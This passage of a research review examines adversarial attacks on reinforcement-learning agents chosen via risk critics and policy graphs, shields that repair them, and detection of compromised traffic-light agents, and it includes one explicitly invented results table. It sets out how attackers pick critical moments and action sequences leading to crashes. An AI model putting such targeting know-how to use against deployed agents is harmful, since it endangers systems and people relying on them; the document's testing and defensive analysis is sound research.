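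The repair is a shield that leaves the original policy unchanged. The shield replaces the next action with one from a safety policy whenever the risk critic's estimate for that action exceeds a threshold. Shefin and colleagues tested safety policies from two earlier methods, AdvExRL and RRL-MF. They also tested SQRL, which has no separate safety policy and so replaces the whole agent. The attack harmed the original agent most and AdvExRL least, with RRL-MF and SQRL in between.

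AdvExRL had an advantage in this test. Its safety policy learned to behave as differently as possible from an adversary, and the adversary in the attack comes from the same earlier work, by two of the xSRL researchers and a colleague. An attacker that AdvExRL had not been trained against might do more damage. The shield also relies on the same risk critic that selected the states to attack, so it is most likely to intervene in those states. It can help only if it acts after the attacker, so someone who controls the motors directly could bypass it.

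### Failures that remain after the repair

Shefin and colleagues also ran their experiments in a second task, Maze. Le and colleagues later tested the same kind of shield in both tasks, without an attacker. To look for safety violations, they used the model checker Storm to check for paths to unsafe nodes in the CAPS graph, and they ran a search that starts from risky states and favours regions with little recorded data.

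| Task | Search, no shield | Search, with shield | Graph check, no shield | Graph check, with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 94 | 63 | 5 to 11 | 0 |
| Navigation 2 | 86 | 57 | 5 to 11 | 0 |

The shield removed about a third of the violations found by the search. After the repair, the graph check found no violations, but the search still found 63 and 57. An engineer who rebuilt the graph after adding a shield and saw no path to failure could easily conclude, wrongly, that the agent was safe.

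However, the search counts a violation whenever the risk critic's estimate exceeds a threshold, whether or not the agent hits anything. It starts from the states with the highest estimated risk, so finding a violation in the first rollout in every task is unsurprising. As printed, the algorithm also alters some states without placing the simulator in them, so the agent might never reach them. The same critic guides the search, triggers the shield and is used to count violations, so an error in it would affect all three. The fall of a third is therefore weak evidence about how many collisions the shield prevents.

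Le and colleagues also replaced CAPS with k-means clusters, keeping the number of abstract states similar. With k-means, Storm found two violations in Navigation 2 and none in Maze or in a third task, insulin dosing. With CAPS, it found 5 to 11 per task. The CAPS graphs also matched the agent's actions more often. In Navigation 2, for example, they matched 83 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for k-means. These results are evidence that the grouping affects which failures a graph reveals. But a path in a graph can combine pieces of different rollouts, so the researchers would have to replay each violation in the simulator to show that CAPS found more real failures rather than more false alarms.

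### The missing comparison

The xSRL attack shows that an adversary can do a lot of damage in states the critic rates as risky, but not that the graph helped to find them. The rule for identifying a safety-critical state uses only the critic's estimate for that state, so an attacker could apply it during an episode without building a graph. Shefin and colleagues describe a slightly different procedure when they report the attack, which picks nodes with a high average risk and attacks a share of the states inside them. This procedure uses the grouping of states into nodes but not the transitions between nodes, and averaging can hide a dangerous state among safe ones.

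The experiment also has no attacks at random states. Replacing half of an agent's actions with hostile ones might do serious damage almost anywhere. To isolate what the graph adds, the same adversary would have to make the same number of attacks at random moments, at the moments the critic alone rates as riskiest, and at moments chosen from the graph. Suppose each method attacks 100 lander episodes:

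| How the attacker chooses the moments | Crashes in 100 episodes |
|---|---|
| At random | 30 |
| By the critic alone | 62 |
| From the graph | 65 |

In this invented result, guidance from the critic clearly helps find weak points, since critic-guided attacks beat random ones by 32 percentage points, nearly five times the standard error. Graph-guided attacks beat critic-guided ones by another 3 points, less than half the standard error of about 7. Reliably detecting a true difference of 5 points would take about 1,500 episodes per method.

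The attacks being compared have to cover the same number of time steps, because an agent may spend one step in one node and 50 in another. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) applies this kind of control to attacks that remove some of a player's options in a simplified poker game. Its random attack affects exactly as many states as its learned one, and the paper also tracks the share of decisions affected. The budget should also include the episodes used to choose targets. Zolfagharian and colleagues concede that random testing might beat their guided search when simulations are fast, because random testing can run many more episodes. An xSRL attacker uses 500 episodes to build the graph before the attack begins.

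Several of the xSRL researchers have since run a test with a better control, though without a policy graph. In *Interpretable Failure Analysis in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shefin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) studied teams in which one agent's mistake can spread to others. They attacked an agent with equal strength at two moments in the same episode, a "critical" moment, when the critic's output suggested that the agent's action strongly affected a teammate, and a "robust" moment, when it did not. The table shows how often the critical-moment attack had the larger effect; chance is 50 per cent. Instability is the time during which small changes in what an agent observes could sharply change its behaviour. MADDPG and HATRPO are the training algorithms.

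| Task | Algorithm | Longer instability | Larger fall in estimated value | Larger fall in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, 3 agents | MADDPG | 77.7% | 51.2% | 48.4% |
| Navigation, 3 agents | HATRPO | 74.0% | 59.6% | 62.3% |
| Navigation, 5 agents | MADDPG | 71.3% | 49.9% | 51.2% |
| Navigation, 5 agents | HATRPO | 82.4% | 72.1% | 56.6% |
| StarCraft II | MADDPG | 54.5% | 53.2% | 47.7% |
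| StarCraft II | HATRPO | 59.7% | 45.7% | 52.7% |

The researchers conclude that measuring instability reveals vulnerabilities that measuring reward does not. The figures also allow a less favourable reading, because in four of the six cases, attacking at a critical moment reduced reward more than attacking at a robust one only about half the time, as chance would predict. A state can be critical by a network's own measure even if an attack there does the team little harm. Any comparison of graph-guided attacks should therefore count actual failures.

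The comparison should also include methods that don't use a graph. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) chooses when to attack by predicting how far the Q-values will fall over the next few steps. *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* (2023) finds critical states in recordings of the agent. In Pong, attacks at those states improved on the previous best method by 18.63 per cent, measured by the change in the agent's win rate.

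For small tasks, exact calculation could replace running thousands of episodes. *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies via Model Checking* (2022) describes how to build the Markov chain that results when an attacker changes each number in the agent's observation by at most ε in every reachable state. An analyst could attack one state at a time, compute the rise in the probability of failure, and check whether the states with the largest rises lie in the nodes the graph marks.

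A graph is most likely to help an attacker when the attack needs several moves. The risk critic estimates what will happen if the agent follows its own policy after the next action. It doesn't identify which sequence of disturbances would lead from a safe node to a crash. An attacker can find such a sequence by following the arrows of a graph, much as ARLIN's attacker does for the final move. No experiment described here compares a multi-step attack planned on a graph with one planned by other means.

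### Using policy graphs to spot compromised agents

Policy graphs may also help defenders notice an attack in progress. *BARD-MARL* (Murimi, 2026) tested this in simulated traffic grids where each traffic light is an agent that exchanges information with its neighbours. Some of the lights are compromised and either stay on one phase, receive inverted or noisy traffic readings, or all aim for the same phase in a coordinated attack.

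Murimi sorts all observations into eight clusters and builds a graph for each light. A node is a combination of a cluster and an action. The detector measures properties such as the number of nodes and arrows, how densely they connect and how predictable the transitions are. It adds statistics from the communication system and uses Isolation Forest, an algorithm that looks for outliers, to rank the lights by suspicion. The table shows the average AUROC over four attacks, with 10, 20 or 30 per cent of the lights compromised:

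| Evidence | 25 lights | 100 lights |
|---|---|---|
| Graph features and communication statistics | 0.581 | 0.727 |
| Graph features only | 0.579 | 0.701 |
| Communication statistics only | 0.467 | 0.340 |
| Unusual observations only | 0.462 | 0.663 |
| Random choice | 0.523 | 0.497 |

In the larger grid, the graph features did well against fixed-phase attacks (0.895) and coordinated attacks (0.880), but were close to chance for inverted readings (0.503) and noise (0.524). Looking for unusual observations worked better against inverted readings (0.628) and noise (0.607). In the smaller grid, a check for inconsistent messages averaged 0.632 on the three attacks for which Murimi reports it, while the graph features averaged 0.592 on the same three.

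The best single results are much higher. With 10 per cent of the lights compromised, the graph features reached 0.917 against a coordinated attack in the smaller grid, and the combined detector reached 0.982 in the larger one. But the graph features' average against coordinated attacks in the smaller grid is 0.602, so they averaged only 0.44, worse than chance, when 20 or 30 per cent of the lights were compromised. Outlier detection may fail when many attackers behave alike, because they no longer stand out.

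Removing the graph features clearly hurts the combined detector, but this does not show that the graph itself is useful. Murimi's "policy-graph" features include plain statistics such as average reward, the variety of a light's actions and how often it repeats its most common one. A light stuck on one phase always repeats the same action, which these statistics can reveal without a graph. Murimi did not test a detector that keeps these statistics and drops only the nodes and arrows, which would isolate the graph's contribution.

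Finding a compromised light is also easier than dealing with it. With 10 of 100 lights compromised, about 8 of the 10 that the detector flagged were in fact compromised, though the detector was given the share of compromised lights in advance, which an operator would not know. Murimi then tried cutting communication with flagged lights, which leaves a compromised light in control of its own junction. The results did not meet the success criteria set beforehand, and in one case with noisy readings, cutting communication made traffic significantly worse.

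### Whether to publish a graph

Tapley and Weissman warn that the methods engineers use to find weaknesses before deployment also expose those weaknesses to attackers. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise urges caution about public explanation systems in safety-critical or competitive settings, citing attacks that use explanations to choose which inputs to disturb and when.

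How much a graph helps an attacker depends on what else the attacker has. ARLIN's attack requires a way to change the agent's actions and to work out its current cluster. Anyone who can change the actions could crash the lander without a graph, so the graph mainly makes the attack less conspicuous. A graph alone is little use if its nodes are numbered clusters of activations, because an outsider can't tell when the agent is in cluster 7. Descriptive labels such as "tilted and near the ground" make a graph more useful to engineers, but they also help an attacker recognize when to strike.

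Keeping the graph secret offers limited protection, because attackers have other methods. AIhub's *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (2020) describes how researchers trained opponents for simulated humanoid robots with less than 3 per cent of the training steps that the victims had received. The opponents reliably beat most victims while flailing on the ground. *Learning from the Test* (2026) presents a tester that needs only the agent's observed states, actions and rewards, and lists proprietary agents and third-party services as possible subjects. Someone with this data could also build a policy graph without the owner's help.

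The case for testing before deployment is therefore stronger than the case against it, because others may find the weak points that engineers don't look for. *A Framework for Adversarial Analysis of Decision Support Systems Prior to Deployment* (2025) ranks attacks on an agent in a strategy game by which observation they alter and at which time step, and tests whether they also work on agents with other architectures or training algorithms. Engineers can use such a ranking to decide what to fix first.

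Engineers can test an agent without publishing the results immediately, however. They can share the graph with those who have to repair or approve the agent, and withhold from publication details of unrepaired weaknesses, especially the rules for recognising a node and the actions that lead from it to failure. After a repair, they should repeat the attacks as well as redraw the graph, because Le and colleagues' search still found dozens of violations when their graphs showed none.
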